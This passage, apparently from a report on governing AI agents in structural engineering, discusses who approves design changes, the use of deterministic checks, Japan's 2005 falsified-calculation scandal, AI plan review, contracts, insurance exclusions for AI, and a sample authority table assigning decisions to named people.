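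At Citicorp Center, too, a contractor proposed a cheaper joint and the engineer's office accepted it without reviewing it properly. An AI agent that suggests easier details will produce many more such proposals, each with a tidy drawing and a plausible reason. As with the late work on the Florida bridge, the earlier approval does not cover such a change, so the approval form for the change must name the person who calculated the new connection. If the name is missing, the release software should block the drawing. Software can also list every difference between the fabricator's model and the engineer's, which is useful because people tend to miss small changes in large sets of drawings.

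### The case for letting software accept

If human approval can be this empty, perhaps software should give final approval for some narrow tasks. A deterministic check is much more promising for this than a language model. In the PE-Loop experiment, more than half of the designs that a language model accepted broke a limit.

Suppose an engineer compares 80 utilisation ratios with the limit on each of 30 projects, making 2,400 comparisons. If the engineer misreads one in 500, about five will be wrong. A tested program makes the comparison the same way every time, unaffected by fatigue or financial interest, and anyone can read the rule it applied. If an engineer then approves every result that the program has passed, the approval adds delay and a named approver but very little safety. It may do harm by letting everyone believe that a person has checked the results.

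Building law already accepts some structures if they follow fixed rules. American house-building codes, for example, contain tables of permitted spans for timber floor joists. In many places a builder can pick a joist from the table without hiring an engineer, because the committee that wrote the table has already done the engineering. A program that applies the same table to the same joists makes no new engineering decision.

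Some cities go further with rooftop solar panels. Installers answer a fixed set of questions about a standard home installation in SolarAPP+, a system that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed. If the answers meet the rules, the installer can get a permit at once, without a plan reviewer. The city decides whether to adopt the system and which projects may use it, and an inspector visits after the installation. This allocation of authority is close to level 4, although the software is a rule-based system and not an AI agent.

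These examples resemble a good operating envelope in that the cases are standard, experts agreed the rule beforehand, and the user supplies facts that are fairly easy to confirm. A joist table works because a builder can measure the span with a tape, but the floor-beam agent has no equally simple way to confirm that the load in the brief is current.

The argument justifies letting deterministic software reject any design that fails a check, unless the engineer of record overrides the rejection in writing. It also justifies letting the software decide whether a ratio is below its limit, without an engineer having to confirm it by eye. It gives much weaker support for letting software accept the whole design, because someone still has to decide whether the load is right and whether the rule suits the beam.

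### Japan's certified programs

A case in Japan shows the danger of reviewers trusting a program's certificate too much. The construction ministry certified structural calculation programs, and designers who used a certified program could submit less supporting paperwork. In November 2005 the ministry disclosed that an architect, Hidetsugu Aneha, had falsified earthquake calculations for blocks of flats and hotels. Investigators linked him to nearly 100 buildings. Some had less than half of the required earthquake resistance, and residents had to leave.

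The programs calculated correctly, but Aneha had reduced the earthquake forces he entered and in some cases combined pages from different runs to make the submission look consistent. Private inspection companies and local governments both passed his calculations with a certificate for the program but without the evidence they needed about the particular run.

Reforms that took effect in June 2007 added a second structural review, by specialists outside the design team, for larger or more complex buildings. The rules cover steel buildings with four or more storeys, so the office building followed in this report would need that review in Japan. The government also cancelled the old program certificates and set up a new scheme that lets a reviewer rerun the certified program on the designer's electronic input, which makes swapped pages much easier to detect. The public building official, or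 a private body that the government has designated, still issues the confirmation that allows construction to start.

The reforms stalled applications while designers and reviewers learned the new procedures, and housing starts fell sharply in the second half of 2007. A regulator who adds a check after a scandal needs enough qualified people to carry it out.

Rerunning a calculation cannot reveal a load that was entered in good faith but is wrong, so the Japanese scheme also has human reviewers judge the assumptions. To check an AI agent's work, a reviewer would need the saved input file, the solver version and the source of every load, because a printed report can be assembled from mismatched runs as easily now as in 2005.

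### Who signs after an automated plan review

Current AI plan-review tools have less authority than SolarAPP+. After the wildfires of January 2025, officials in the Los Angeles area introduced Archistar's eCheck to help homeowners rebuild. The tool compares plans with planning and building rules and flags possible problems before formal review. The public authority still decides on the permit, and its officials can use the findings much as an engineer uses a first cross-check of shop drawings.

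The tool could still influence the decision more than the procedure suggests. If reviewers look only at the items the tool flagged, the tool has in effect accepted everything else. The Sleipner A design had the same weakness, because engineers checked only the locations that the software picked. A building department can test for this by having a reviewer examine a few plans each month without seeing the tool's findings, then comparing the reviewer's findings with the tool's.

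Automated plan review also changes how far a design firm can rely on a permit. A firm that used to rely on an experienced plan checker to question odd details may now get its comments from a program that looks for specific violations. The firm should count the permit as one of its independent checks only if it knows who or what reviewed the plans.

### What contracts allow a firm to hand over

A firm that delegates a task to software generally remains liable for it. The AIA's general conditions for construction, A201, set out how design work is delegated between people. If the contract requires the contractor to design part of the work, such as a staircase, the owner and architect must specify the design criteria. The contractor must then have a licensed professional prepare the design and sign and seal the drawings. An AI system cannot fill that role, so a fabricator who uses an AI agent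 to design connections still needs a licensed engineer to take responsibility for them.

The same document covers changes like the one at the Hyatt Regency. If a contractor's drawings depart from the contract documents, the architect's approval does not excuse the departure unless the contractor pointed it out and the architect specifically agreed to it in writing. A contract for AI-prepared work could extend this rule to the agent by requiring it to list every change it made since the last approved version, so that an approval would never cover a change it didn't mention.

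PEGNL advises that contracts should settle who owns AI-generated material and who is liable for work that AI influenced. A design contract should also name the autonomy scale, the level for each task and the person who may change that level. Otherwise, a client might expect engineers to check every beam while the firm checks only a sample, and both could believe they are following the contract.

Software suppliers' terms limit what the firm can recover. Suppose a subscription costs $20,000 a year, the supplier caps its liability at one year's fees, and a misread load leads to $600,000 of strengthening work. The firm can recover at most $20,000 from the supplier, and the firm or its insurer has to pay the other $580,000.

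### Insurance exclusions for AI

Insurers may not pay claims that involve AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These matter most to fabricators and contractors, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. Design errors normally fall under professional liability insurance, for which the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion covering claims that arise from almost any use of AI. Insurers choose whether to add such exclusions, so firms doing the same work may have very different cover.

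These exclusions can depend on the kind of software used, regardless of how carefully people checked its output. An exclusion for generative AI would probably not apply to a deterministic solver, but it might apply to an agent that runs the solver. Under the broadest wording, a firm could keep its agent at level 2, check every beam and still lose its cover. The autonomy level may therefore make no difference to the insurer, even though it may matter to the engineer's licensing board.

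An AI exclusion can also remove cover for past work. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the firm did the work. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at the 2027 renewal, a claim in 2028 about a beam designed with AI in 2025 may not be covered. A firm that has used an agent on forty buildings could lose cover for its work on all of them at once.

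Promising too much can also leave a firm uninsured for some errors. Professional liability insurance generally covers negligence, meaning work below the standard of a reasonably careful engineer, but often excludes guarantees that go beyond that standard. A firm that promises a client "error-free AI design" may therefore have to pay, without help from its insurer, for an error that a careful engineer could have made.

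Before raising a task's autonomy level, a firm should get written confirmation from its insurer that the policy covers the task at the new level, and ask again at each renewal. If the insurer refuses, the firm can keep the task at a lower level the policy covers or stop using the agent for it. The insurer has no authority over the design, but in practice it may be able to veto the level.

### A sample authority table

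The table below is an example for the floor-beam agent and the four-storey steel office, and a firm would have to adapt it to its own contracts and local law. Raising a level requires two people and a file of evidence. Anyone involved may stop the work, because an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than a missed one.

| Decision | What software may do | Who decides | What that person needs first | Who must not decide alone |
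|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the loads | Extract each load and cite its source | Project engineer | The current brief and architect's plans | Whoever wrote the agent's instructions |
| Accept and seal the beam schedule | Prepare the package, and reject any beam that fails a limit | Engineer of record | A record showing that someone checked every beam | The project manager |
| Change the design after acceptance | Propose the change and list every difference | Engineer of record | A new calculation for each affected member and connection, with a name on it | The detailer or fabricator |
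| Grant the permit | Flag missing information and possible violations | Building official | The sealed documents and the plan reviewer's findings | The designer or the software supplier |
| Release for fabrication | Block files that do not match the issued revision | Owner's representative | The engineer's issued documents and the permit status | The fabricator |
| Start the machine | Refuse to start | Operator | The released file, a clear zone and that day's equipment check | Anyone who cannot see the zone |
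| Raise the agent's level | Supply its logs | Technical director, with the engineer of record's consent on live projects | Evidence for this version, and the insurer's written confirmation | The agent's developer, or a manager whose budget benefits |
| Lower the level or stop work | Stop itself and report why | Any engineer, checker or operator | A reason, which they can write down afterwards | No restriction |
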